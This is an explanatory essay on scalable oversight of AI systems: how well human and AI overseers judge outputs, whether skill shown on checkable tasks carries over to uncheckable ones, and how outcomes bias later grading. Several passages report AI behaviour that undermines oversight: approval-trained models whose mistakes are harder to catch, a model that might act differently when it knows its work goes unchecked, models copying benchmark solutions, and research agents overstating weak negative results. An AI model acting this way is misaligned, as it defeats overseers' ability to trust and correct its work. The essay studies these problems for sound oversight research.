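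An overseer's accuracy can also be misleading when the system she checks is usually right. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) found that Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer to school mathematics problems more than 90% of the time. A judge who believed everything it argued would therefore have been more than 90% accurate without checking anything. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose a score that takes the log of the probability a judge gives the true answer when a model argues for it, and subtracts the log of the probability she gives the false answer when a model argues for that. If these probabilities are 0.8 and 0.6, the score is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. A judge who believes everything gets zero. This is a better test of an overseer, but it requires questions with known answers,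 and they concede that methods that do well on such questions may not work as well elsewhere.

### Research ideas before and after the experiments

A research proposal has no verifier, but someone can carry out the idea and observe the results. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) asked 43 researchers to each spend about 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea for a new way to prompt language models. Experts had written 19 of the ideas, and an AI system had generated 24. Reviewers had already scored the proposals from 1 to 10, and 58 reviewers then scored the finished projects on the same scale without knowing where the ideas came from.

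| Quality | Experts' ideas, before and after | AI's ideas, before and after | Correlation between the two scores, experts' ideas | Correlation between the two scores, AI's ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91, then 4.90 | 5.78, then 4.73 | −0.08 | −0.02 |
| Excitement | 4.40, then 4.48 | 5.65, then 3.90 | 0.21 | −0.32 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83, then 4.78 | 6.00, then 4.13 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
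| Overall | 4.60, then 3.97 | 5.38, then 3.41 | 0.16 | −0.09 |

The AI system's ideas scored higher than the experts' as proposals, but their scores fell much more when the ideas were carried out, and the advantage disappeared. The reviewers' judgments of the proposals were therefore a worse guide to the AI's ideas than to the experts'. The researchers had replaced studies with human participants or raters in six of the AI's proposals with cheaper automatic evaluation, but leaving those six out did not change the result.

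The experts' ideas kept about the same average score on three of the four qualities, but the first and later scores of individual ideas were almost uncorrelated in both groups, so the stable averages don't show that the reviewers could tell which ideas would work. The reviewers may have had some skill that the study was too small to detect, since a correlation must be about 0.46 to be statistically significant with 19 ideas and about 0.40 with 24. The later scores were also opinions, though better informed, and disagreement among reviewers would weaken any correlation. Some of the first reviewers weren't really forecasting, because they scored a proposal on the assumption that its experiments would succeed.

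In a separate study also led by Jiaxin Wen, *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025), experts predicted which of two ideas from published papers had done better on a set of standard tests. The 25 experts, five for each of five topics, spent about nine minutes on each pair.

| Source of the prediction | Correct out of 45 pairs |
|---|---|
| Majority vote of five experts | 22 (48.9%) |
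| Most accurate expert on each topic, chosen afterwards | 27 (60.0%) |
| A language model trained on earlier results | 29 (64.4%) |

The experts did no better than chance, though 45 pairs leave a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. Individual experts agreed with their group's majority 75% of the time, which is not far above the rate of about 69% expected if five people tossed coins.

The trained model was a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 that had learned from 6,000 earlier pairs and could search the literature. It was right on 77% of all 1,585 test pairs, while GPT-4.1 without this training was right on about half. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) reports a similar result with a much smaller model. After training on recorded results, that model chose the better idea 77.1% of the time,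 compared with 61.1% for the larger GPT-5 without such training.

These results suggest that descriptions of research ideas contain valid cues that the experts were missing, much as the baseball scouts were. A researcher who spends 100 hours on an idea sees few results in a year, and only for ideas she thought worth trying, whereas the models learned from thousands of results. However, the models' advantage may be smaller outside the published literature, which leaves out many failures. Wen and colleagues tested their system on 33 comparisons involving unpublished ideas, and it was right 21 times. Someone guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. They also couldn't rule out that their system relied on superficial features of the descriptions.

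Experts who predict badly on average may still know which of their predictions to trust. In *SciPredict* (2026), experts predicted the results of experiments in the natural sciences and were right about 20% of the time. They were right 80% of the time on the questions they considered most predictable and 5% of the time on those they considered least predictable. The AI models had similar overall accuracy, between 14% and 26%, but could not identify the questions they would answer correctly. An overseer who can judge their own predictions as well as these experts could decide the easy cases and have the rest tested by experiment.

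Experimenters can also produce results that an overseer would not otherwise see. *TasteVal* (2026) collects experiments that people and AI models have proposed, together with the scores the experiments achieved. It asks models to predict those scores from the experiments' descriptions alone. Researchers could test human reviewers in the same way.

### Developers' beliefs about their own speed

Software developers who use AI have to judge whether it is helping them. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 developers listed 246 real tasks from projects they knew well. The researchers randomly allowed or prohibited AI on each task.

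| Who estimated, and when | Effect of AI on the time a task takes |
|---|---|
| Developers, before the tasks | 24% less |
| Developers, after the study | 20% less |
| Experts in economics | 39% less |
| Experts in machine learning | 38% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

The developers seem to have had plenty of prompt feedback on how long their tasks took, since they had worked on their projects for an average of five years and the tasks took about two hours. But they couldn't see how long a task done with AI would have taken without it. They could compare tasks done with and without AI, but each developer did only about 15 tasks in the study, and some tasks take minutes while others take hours, so a difference of 19% is hard to notice. Becker and colleagues could estimate the effect because they assigned AI at random and combined all the developers' tasks.

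The slowdown itself is probably out of date. METR, the research organisation that ran the trial, began another in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced task time by 18% for developers from the first trial and by 4% for new recruits, but both margins of error included no effect. The original estimate ranged from 2% to 39% more time.

METR believes the true savings are probably larger, because the new trial lost many of the cases where AI helps most. Some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made it easier to refuse. Random assignment can't correct for tasks developers never submit. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that newer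 models speed developers up but calls this kind of trial unreliable.

The developers' optimism may therefore be more accurate now than in early 2025, but this doesn't show that they have become better judges, because the tools also improved. There is some evidence that they can tell where AI will help. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the new data and estimated a speedup of 12% on tasks where developers had predicted a large benefit, compared with 6% overall. The estimate comes from the same incomplete set of tasks.

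A later survey suggests that people can become more cautious when they know about past errors. METR (2026) asked people how much AI had increased the value of their work, and its own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR thinks this may be because they remembered the earlier gap between belief and measurement. Nobody measured the true values, so the lower estimates may not be more accurate.

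### When the verifier is wrong

People can get useful results without a verifier, as the examples of research ideas and developers' speed show. The claim that a verifier lets overseers develop provable skill also has exceptions, partly because verifiers make mistakes.

AI companies used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects, to compare their models. Each problem has tests that should fail on the original code and pass on the fixed code, and tests that check whether the fix broke anything else. OpenAI built the set in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 problems and removing those with unsuitable tests or unclear descriptions.

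*Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes OpenAI's audit of 138 problems that one of its models, o3, did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found that 82 of the problems (59.4%) still had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required particular details of the code and so rejected solutions that worked. A reviewer who used those test results as feedback would learn to reject good patches.

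The 82 problems are about 16% of the full set, but the audit can't show how many faults the other 362 problems contain. Because it examined problems that o3 kept failing, it was also more likely to find tests that wrongly reject good solutions than tests that accept bad ones, which make a problem look easy.

OpenAI recommended another set, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. It later audited that set too and estimated that about 30% of its tasks are broken (*Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*). The company then withdrew its endorsement, according to the technology news site The Decoder (*OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*). The rating firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models had copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. A copied solution may work and deserve to pass, but it isn't evidence that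 the model can solve a new problem.

Faults like these can also affect tasks that have no verifier. OpenAI warns that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases. Someone reviewing the argument for releasing a system may rely on its test scores to judge what it can do. If the tests reject good solutions, the scores will understate the system's abilities, and the reviewer may never find out.

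### Results without skill

Even accurate feedback doesn't always produce skill. Companies often run A/B tests, which compare two versions of a web page by showing each to randomly chosen visitors. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), 15 people with at least two years' experience running such tests predicted the results of 50 of them. They were right 48.5% of the time overall and 49.3% of the time when they were highly confident.

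The experts' majority vote was right in 24 of the 50 cases. Combining their opinions didn't help because they tended to make the same mistakes. If the correlation between experts' answers is ρ, then n experts carry about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.54, 15 experts carry about as much information as 1.8 independent ones. The researchers found similar agreement among AI judges.

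These practitioners didn't learn, even though they worked in a field with clear outcomes. A page's appearance may reveal too little about how visitors will respond, or the practitioners, like the blackjack dealers, may not have paid enough attention.

AI systems can fail to learn from results too. In *The Little Scientist* (2026), AI agents wrote programs and predicted a range for each program's score before seeing it. The score fell inside the predicted range 32% to 61% of the time, depending on the version of the system, and most misses were predictions that were too high. Calibration did not improve during a run, although the agents had a history of their earlier predictions. An AI overseer with access to past results may therefore need further training before it can use them.

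For long agent runs and safety arguments, the first difficulty is still getting enough results of any kind. Until someone collects them, the main alternative is to test overseers on similar tasks with known answers, which helps only if their skill carries over to the real ones.

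## Does skill proven on checkable tasks carry over to uncheckable ones?

An employer who wants to trust an overseer on tasks without known answers can first test her on tasks that have them. Suppose she judges 200 AI outputs that somebody can check and is right on 183 of them, or 91.5%. The employer concludes that she will be right at about the same rate on another 800 outputs that nobody can check. This inference would be sound if the 200 were a random sample of all 1,000, but checkable outputs usually differ from uncheckable ones in some systematic way, so her accuracy on the 800 may be different.

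One of the conclusion's three assumptions is that the same cues matter in both sets of tasks. A reviewer of mathematical answers can test a formula by putting numbers into it, but this habit won't help her judge a research plan.

She also needs the cues she learned on checkable tasks to stay valid on uncheckable ones. When a task has no verifier, developers often reward a model for winning approval. In experiments by Wen and colleagues, this made the model's mistakes harder to catch. A clear, consistent argument might therefore be a good sign that an answer is correct on checkable tasks but a poor one on the rest.

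The last assumption is that whether an output can be checked is unrelated to how easy it is to judge. Suppose half of the 1,000 outputs are easy to judge and half are hard, and the overseer is right about 95% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones. If 180 of the 200 checkable outputs are easy, she will be right about 171 easy ones and 12 hard ones, or 91.5% of the 200. But 480 of the other 800 are hard, so she will be right about only 592 of them, or 74%.

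The employer can correct for this if someone can tell which outputs are hard without knowing the answers. But the 60% figure would then rest on only 20 outputs, with a margin of error of about 21 percentage points. If no hard outputs can be checked, the employer can't make the correction. Similarly, if every judge detains a certain kind of defendant, court records can't show what those defendants would have done if released.

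### What people carry from one task to another

Weather forecasters are among the best-calibrated experts when they predict rain. But in 1985 Keren found that meteorologists were no better calibrated than students on general-knowledge questions. Their calibration on rain was therefore a poor guide to how far to trust their confidence on subjects such as rivers and capitals.

Some psychologists think people use different processes to judge future events and to judge their own knowledge. If so, a general-knowledge quiz would be a poor way to choose forecasters.

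Calibration carries over to some similar tasks. It seems to have done so for two of the Denver forecasters and, to a modest extent, for the people Lichtenstein and Fischhoff trained. But an employer can't use these results to determine in advance which tasks are similar enough.

Other parts of good judgment may be more general. In 2017, Mellers and colleagues tested whether the Good Judgment Project's superforecasters also did well on laboratory tasks unlike forecasting. They compared the superforecasters with ordinary forecasters from the same tournaments, who had worked alone and without training in probability, and with undergraduates who had never taken part. The table shows how many people in each group correctly answered each of four questions.

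| Task | Superforecasters | Ordinary forecasters | Undergraduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the more informative of two medical tests | 77% | 63% | 54% |
| Seeing that a test could not improve the treatment decision | 71% | 63% | 38% |
| Calculating the chance of cancer after a positive mammogram | 40% | 18% | 11% |
| Calculating the chance of HIV after a positive test | 78% | 49% | 44% |

Superforecasters did at least as well as the other groups on every kind of task. They also gave words more precise meanings. In one survey, their lowest and highest plausible readings of "almost certain" were 20 percentage points apart on average, compared with 32 for ordinary forecasters and 39 for undergraduates. But when superforecasters got a probability problem wrong, they were usually about as far off as others who did. They did better on those problems because they more often knew or applied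 the right rule, which they may have learned during the project.

The results support the idea that good judgment has a general component, and intelligence may be part of it. They give much less reason to trust a particular person on a new task. Scores on different kinds of laboratory task had an average correlation of only 0.20. At that correlation, someone above average on one kind of task has about a 56% chance of being above average on another.

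A combined score from all the tasks correlated more strongly with being a superforecaster, at 0.46 in the first survey and 0.60 in the second. However, superforecasters made up half of the participants in the first survey and a fifth in the second. Including so many top forecasters makes the relationship look stronger than it would be among forecasters in general.

### Sandwiching

In 2021 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a way to study whether people can oversee a model that knows more than they do. Researchers choose a task at which the model is better than non-experts but worse than experts, which is why the method is called sandwiching. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help. When the non-experts are satisfied, experts score the result.

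In Cotra's example, people without medical training try to get sound medical advice from a model trained on both good research and nonsense. They can't consult a clinician or the medical literature. Experts score the advice and can catch mistakes that would otherwise be discovered only when someone acted on it.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran a simplified version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. One group of five people answered specialised exam questions, and another five answered questions about stories of about 5,000 words that they had only five minutes to read. Both groups could chat with an AI model that often made mistakes. The questions had known answers, so the researchers didn't need experts to score them.

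| Who answered | Exam questions correct | Story questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Vote of the people with the model, weighted by confidence | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Published estimates for expert performance | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People and the model did better together than either did alone. Some participants, for example, asked about each possible answer in a separate conversation to catch the model contradicting itself. But access to the model raised people's average confidence on the exam questions from 54% to 80%. When their combined vote had the highest confidence the scale allowed (99%), it was right only 81% of the time.

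The experiment left out the hardest part of the overseer's job, which is deciding, without seeing the correct answers, whether her method is reliable enough to use. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, so they could find out which ways of questioning the model worked. The answers may not have taught them much, since their accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the experiment.

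Bowman and colleagues also left out the best person in each of the two groups, because both had beaten the model without its help. Sandwiching requires people who know less than the model, but dropping the strongest participants makes it harder to see cases where the model doesn't help.

A method that works with a cooperative model may fail with one that is arguing for a particular answer. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues had AI models argue for right and wrong answers to school mathematics problems in front of a weaker AI judge. The true answer had a smaller advantage when the judge could question a single advocate than when it heard no arguments, and the largest advantage when two advocates debated. The experiment used only 100 questions and one judge model, so the result may not generalize.

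Researchers still use sandwiching. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies it to people who ask an AI system for software but can't fully specify what they want or check what they get. It compares what their supervision achieves with what expert supervision could achieve. Such a comparison is possible only while experts can still judge the work reliably.

### Easy-to-hard generalization

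Other researchers study whether the model can carry the skill over to uncheckable tasks, so that the overseer doesn't have to. To test this easy-to-hard generalization, they train a model on problems that people can mark reliably, then test it on harder ones whose answers they have withheld.

Suppose a model solves 30% of the hard problems before training, 50% after training on easy problems, and 55% after training on hard ones. Training on easy problems then raises its score by 20 percentage points, compared with 25 for training on hard ones. If this held generally, people could supervise a model on cases they understood and rely on it for the rest.

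But those percentages can be calculated only for hard problems whose answers someone already knows. The model may also have learned to solve these problems from text it was trained on earlier, in which case the easy examples only prompted it to use an ability it already had. Easy examples would then help less on a problem whose solution nobody has written down.

### Training with automatic checks

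Developers now train many models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer and rewards the correct ones. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested whether this also makes models better at open-ended conversation. They trained copies of a small model on 5,000 prompts each and varied the prompts and the source of the reward. A verifier compared the final answer with a known one, while a reward model trained on people's preferences scored the whole response without access to the known answer.

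| Prompts and reward | Mathematics test | Open-ended conversation |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 71.6% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics, with a verifier | 79.8% | 29.9% |
| Mathematics, with a reward model | 78.8% | 34.3% |
| Questions from many subjects, with a verifier | 77.6% | 35.1% |
| Questions from many subjects, with a reward model | 78.6% | 47.8% |
| Conversation, with a reward model | 79.2% | 61.2% |

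The conversation score is how often another AI model preferred a model's answers to those of a reference model, adjusted for length. Training on checkable mathematics raised this score by about 26 percentage points, less than half the gain from training on conversation. More checkable questions didn't seem to close the gap, since a model trained on 46 times as many reached only 30.3%. Training on conversation improved mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did, so skill carried over much better in that direction.

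Part of the 26-point gain may have come from the model simply learning, through practice on mathematics, to answer the question it received, since the original model had no training as a conversational assistant. The comparison may also favour the models that learned from a reward model, because the AI judge's scores probably depend on many of the same qualities. A second judge gave much lower scores (8.9% for mathematics with a verifier and 21.9% for conversation) but ranked the models in the same order. Neither judge's scores can establish that the preferred answers were true or useful. Yin and colleagues studied only small models and single replies, so their results may not apply to long projects.

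Some developers train models directly on uncheckable tasks instead of relying on skill carrying over from checkable ones. *Writing-Zero* (2025) trains a model on creative writing, using a second model to compare pairs of texts according to principles of good writing. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes learning a reward that recognises expert writing, because models trained without a verifier tend to produce fluent but low-quality text. With these methods, developers have to validate the model that judges the writing.

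### Two unpublished research questions

Research mixes checkable and uncheckable work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents couldn't look up the findings. The researchers who wrote the papers had spent months on the same questions, and they reviewed the agents' work as if it were a conference submission.

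The agents used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and extra computing power for experiments. They did all the engineering, including repairing faulty computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed collaborators beforehand, and nine of the eleven who answered had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

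The authors nevertheless rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' own early ones, but abandoned them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. They then reported negative results that those tests were too weak to support. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent. When the researchers repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it used up its budget in just over two days, but its paper had many of the same faults.

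This looks like the fractionated expertise of auditors who are good at checking accounts but poor at spotting fraud. An agent can quickly find out whether its code runs, but it can't run a program to check whether an idea is worth another week of work. But the study did not compare models with different training, so it can't show whether practice on checkable tasks helped with uncheckable ones.

The agents also had AI reviewers to judge their drafts. Their own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the same objections as the human authors. But its ratings, mostly "Weak Reject", were still too generous, and one outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early versions. Because both papers were bad, a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate as the agents' own. Kirgis and colleagues therefore say they can't establish how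 accurate the AI reviewers were.

Two papers are a very small sample. The human reviewers knew that AI had written them, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Expert opinion on research is also an unreliable criterion. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. But the reviewers of the AI papers were confident in their verdicts and gave very low scores, so ordinary disagreement between reviewers probably doesn't explain the rejections. Stronger models might do better, and the researchers plan to test some.

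### What a transfer test needs

A convincing test would begin with a random sample of the overseer's real cases, taken before anyone knew which would be easy to check. Researchers would then find the answer to every case in the sample, even if some took weeks of expert work. If they dropped the difficult ones, the sample would again favor cases that are easy to check.

The sample should contain good and bad work, so that an overseer can't succeed by always giving the same verdict. The work should come from a model with the same training as the one in use, because different training can produce different mistakes. Overseers should judge the work without seeing any answers during the test, and say how confident they are and whether they would rely on their own method. The test should also include several overseers with different scores on checkable tasks, to show whether those who do best on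 those tasks also do best on the others.

Such a test needs many cases. If an overseer's accuracy falls from 90% on checkable tasks to 75% on the rest, researchers need about 100 cases of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, experts needed days to review the work on each question.

Even then, the test could include only questions that experts already know how to settle. Hiding the answers from the overseer recreates her uncertainty, but the test would still exclude questions that remain open because nobody knows what a correct answer would look like. A capable model might also recognise that nobody can check its work on those questions and behave differently.

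Researchers can narrow the gap between checkable and uncheckable tasks by testing overseers on increasingly difficult problems. Suppose an overseer correctly judges 95% of the problems that take an expert an hour to settle, 90% of those that take a day, and 85% of those that take a week. Her accuracy on problems that would take a month could drop to 50%, rather than the 80% or so expected from the trend, if the cues she relies on stop working at that point. Researchers could not have predicted this drop from her earlier results.

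## Can a judgment be graded fairly once the outcome is known?

Some judgments that nobody can check at first can be checked later. Suppose a reviewer approves an AI system for release, and six months later it deletes a customer's records. Her employer wants to know whether she judged badly. Whoever investigates will know the outcome, which she did not, and this knowledge can distort the verdict in two ways. It can make the outcome seem more predictable than it was (hindsight bias), and it can make the decision seem worse even to someone who knows exactly how likely the outcome was (outcome bias).

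### Hindsight bias

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, Fischhoff (2003; first published 1975) gave students short descriptions of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Each description came with four possible outcomes. One group read only the description. Each of four other groups also read a final sentence that reported a different outcome as fact, so three of the four received a false report. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the description.

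Students who didn't know how the war ended gave the British a 34% chance of victory, while those who read that the British had won gave them 57%. Similarly, students gave the Gurkas a 21% chance without knowing the outcome and 38% after reading that the Gurkas had won. In all 24 comparisons, the reported outcome seemed more likely to students who had read it, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The reports also changed which facts seemed important. The description mentioned that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. On a seven-point scale of relevance, students who read of a British victory rated this fact 5.8, and those who read of a Gurka victory rated it 4.1.

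Someone who hears that the Gurkas won might reasonably learn something about mountain warfare, so giving that outcome a higher probability isn't necessarily a mistake. Fischhoff's second experiment addressed this objection by telling new students an outcome and asking them to answer as they would have without knowing it. On average, they still gave the reported outcome a probability 9.2 percentage points higher than students who hadn't been told it. When he asked others to guess the answers of students who hadn't known the outcome, their guesses were 8.7 points higher. Telling a reviewer to ignore the outcome therefore seems to do little good.

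People also misremember their own forecasts. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to estimate the chances of various events. Between two weeks and six months after the visits, the same people tried to recall their estimates. They overstated the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened, and understated those they had given to events they believed hadn't. An expert with this kind of memory will seldom feel surprised, so she will see little reason to change her mind, even in a field where outcomes arrive promptly.

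Two meta-analyses of hindsight bias found similar, fairly small effects. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found an overall correlation of 0.17, equivalent to about 0.35 standard deviations. The effect varied with how familiar people were with the task. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations.

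FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one successful replication of Fischhoff's experiments and two failures. Chen and colleagues' successful replication in 2021 had 890 participants and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. The failures date from 2024 and 2025. Because many earlier studies found hindsight bias, the failures are better evidence that it depends on the task and the participants than that it doesn't exist.

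*Knowledge Updating in Real-World Estimation* describes a newer view that hindsight bias is a by-product of the useful process of updating knowledge. If so, the bias may help people make later estimates, but it still makes them judge earlier ones unfairly.

### Outcome bias

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, tested whether outcomes affect how people rate decisions even when they are told the probabilities. In their first experiment, 20 students read about medical decisions. In one case, a physician decided to perform a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. The students rated the decision on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05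 when the man died. Across seven such pairs of cases, students rated the decision higher after success in 44% of comparisons and lower in 9%.

The students might have suspected that the physician knew more than they did, so another experiment used gambles on a fair roulette wheel. A man turned down a guaranteed $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his choice 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. When he took the $200 instead, they rated it 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

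In the last experiment, people even preferred a lucky decision-maker to a better one. They read about a student who drew cards for both of them, winning $20 each for a red card. The student drew first from a deck with an unknown mix of colours, then switched to an ordinary deck, which is half red. Switching makes sense after a black card, which suggests that the unknown deck has few red ones, but not after a red card. When both draws won, the switch was therefore a mistake, yet 13 people became more willing to let the student choose for them again and only 1 became less willing. When both lost, the switch made sense, but only 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

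In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart case with 692 people online, each of whom saw only one ending. Participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 on average after success and 0.45 after failure, a difference of 1.10 standard deviations. The effect was larger than in the original study, perhaps because many students in that study had seen both endings and repeated their earlier answers. The 2023 result comes from a single scenario, so it isn't a good estimate for decisions in general.

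Seven of the eight students Baron and Hershey asked said that outcomes should not affect their ratings, but their ratings showed the bias anyway. By contrast, most participants in the replication said that outcomes should count. The 44 who disagreed still rated the decision 0.64 standard deviations higher after success, though with so few people the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.1.

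### Expert reviewers

Professional reviewers show the same tendency. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked 112 anesthesiologists to review 21 real cases in which a patient was injured. The researchers wrote a second version of each case, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. Each reviewer saw only one version of each case. The share of reviewers' ratings that were "appropriate" fell by 31 percentage points when a temporary injury was changed to permanent, and rose by 28 points when a permanent injury was changed to temporary.

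With ordinary files, a reviewer might reasonably infer from a permanent injury that there was a mistake the file doesn't mention, such as a slow response. In this experiment, that inference misled reviewers, because the researchers had changed the injury without changing the care.

Shared outcome bias can also make reviewers look more reliable than they are. Cooper's *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies* reports a talk by Frederick Cheney, one of the three researchers, on how often pairs of reviewers agreed about the same malpractice claims. Agreement was fair to good for permanent injuries but only slight for temporary ones. Cheney attributed this to reviewers' tendency to condemn the care whenever the injury is permanent, which would make them agree whether or not they are right. The same bias may partly explain why, in *Peer reviewer agreement for major anesthetic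 mishaps* (1988), 42 anesthesiologists agreed about 48 mishaps more than chance would explain.

Outcomes don't always have such a large effect. Researchers asked community physicians whether they would have referred the patients in several malpractice cases to a specialist. Changing a patient's outcome had little effect on the answers, but changing how the illness had first appeared had a large effect. Asking "What would you have done?" may focus attention on the facts available at the time more than asking whether the care was appropriate, although the two studies also differed in other ways.

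### When an outcome is good evidence

The people who told Aiyer and colleagues that outcomes should count were partly right. Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 decisions at a hospital are careless, and that careless decisions turn out badly 30% of the time and careful ones 10% of the time. Then 60 careless decisions and 80 careful ones turn out badly. A bad outcome raises the chance that a decision was careless from 20% to 43%. That is a good reason to review the decision, but most of the bad outcomes followed careful decisions.

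Baron and Hershey accept this use of outcomes when a reviewer doesn't know everything the decision-maker knew. Once she does, the outcome should have no further effect on her verdict. They also accept that outcomes can correct the probabilities used in later decisions. If 5 of the next 20 patients die from an operation that supposedly kills 8%, the hospital should suspect that the risk is higher for its patients, but the deaths don't make the earlier decisions to operate careless.

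### How many cases it takes

Outcomes are strong evidence of skill only when there are many of them. Suppose an employer knows that one of two reviewers is right 70% of the time and the other 60%, but not which is which. If she picks one at random and sees that reviewer judge a case correctly, the chance that she has picked the better one rises only from 50% to 54%. Even after each has judged 20 cases, the weaker reviewer has about a 30% chance of having done at least as well as the better one.

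A standard formula gives the number of cases each reviewer needs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, using a test that wrongly reports a difference between equally good reviewers 5% of the time:

n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.65 × 0.35) + 0.84 × √(0.7 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.4)]² / (0.7 − 0.6)² ≈ 356

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and the 0.84 to the 80% power, while 0.65 is the average of the two accuracies. If each reviewer learns the outcomes of 20 cases a year, the comparison takes about 18 years, and the reviewers and the work will probably change in that time. Larger differences take much less time to detect, and telling 80% accuracy from 60% requires about 82 cases per reviewer, or four years. If outcomes arrive only for the cases a reviewer approved, the comparison also leaves out the good work she rejected.

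Better designs can reduce the number. The examples in this table all compare accuracies of 70% and 60%.

| Design | Resolved cases needed | Time at 20 cases a year |
|---|---|---|
| Different cases, scored right or wrong | 356 for each reviewer | 18 years |
| The same cases for both reviewers | 155 shared cases | 8 years |
| Different cases, scored by probability | 115 for each reviewer | 6 years |
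| Two groups of 22 reviewers | 430 for each group | 1 year |

Pairing helps because cases that both reviewers get right, or both get wrong, don't affect the comparison. The figure of 155 assumes that only the better reviewer is right on 15% of cases and only the weaker one on 5%. If their mistakes were unrelated, the comparison would need about 359 shared cases. Pairing would still halve the work of finding outcomes, because each outcome can be used to grade both reviewers.

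Probabilities help when reviewers know which cases they can judge. In the example, the employer compares the Brier scores of two well-calibrated reviewers. The better one is 90% sure on half her cases and 50% sure on the rest, while the weaker one is 70% sure on half and 50% sure on the rest. If the better reviewer instead said 70% every time and the weaker one 60%, the employer would need about 377 cases from each to tell them apart, the same number as without probabilities.

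Pooling reviewers works for a question about a group, such as whether people with a certain training judge better than people without it. The figure of 430 allows for true accuracy to vary within each group, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The result would not show which members of the better group are good judges.

No design makes up for extremely rare outcomes. In a trial of oxygen monitors that Cooper describes, only 0.15% of the 20,802 surgical patients had heart attacks after surgery. The trial would have needed about 500,000 patients for a 90% chance of detecting a 25% reduction. An employer who tried to grade safety reviewers by serious accidents alone would face the same problem.

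### Recording, hiding and fixed rules

The most direct remedy for false memories like those in the Nixon study is to write the judgment down before the outcome is known. A useful record includes the probability, the reasons, the information available and what would count as being right. But a record helps only if someone compares it with what happened later. *Preregistration of Psychology Meta Analyses* (2025) examined 100 meta-analyses whose researchers had published their plans in advance. All 100 departed from their plans, typically in nine ways, and the researchers didn't disclose most of the departures.

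Even with a record, a grader may think less of sound reasoning after a bad result. One remedy is to remove the outcome from the file before the grader sees it. The evidence for such blinded review is mostly indirect. Caplan and colleagues showed that changing the outcome changes the verdict, so hiding the outcome should remove its influence, but they didn't test whether blinded verdicts are more accurate. Blinding also can't make reviewers agree about what good care is.

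Hiding the outcome from reviewers is also hard to do well, because organisations mostly investigate decisions that turned out badly, so a reviewer who receives a file can guess that something went wrong. Mixing in similar cases that ended well would make this guess less reliable. The reviewer could also rate the decision first without the outcome and then with it. This would show how much the outcome changed her mind, and still let her use anything it revealed about the case.

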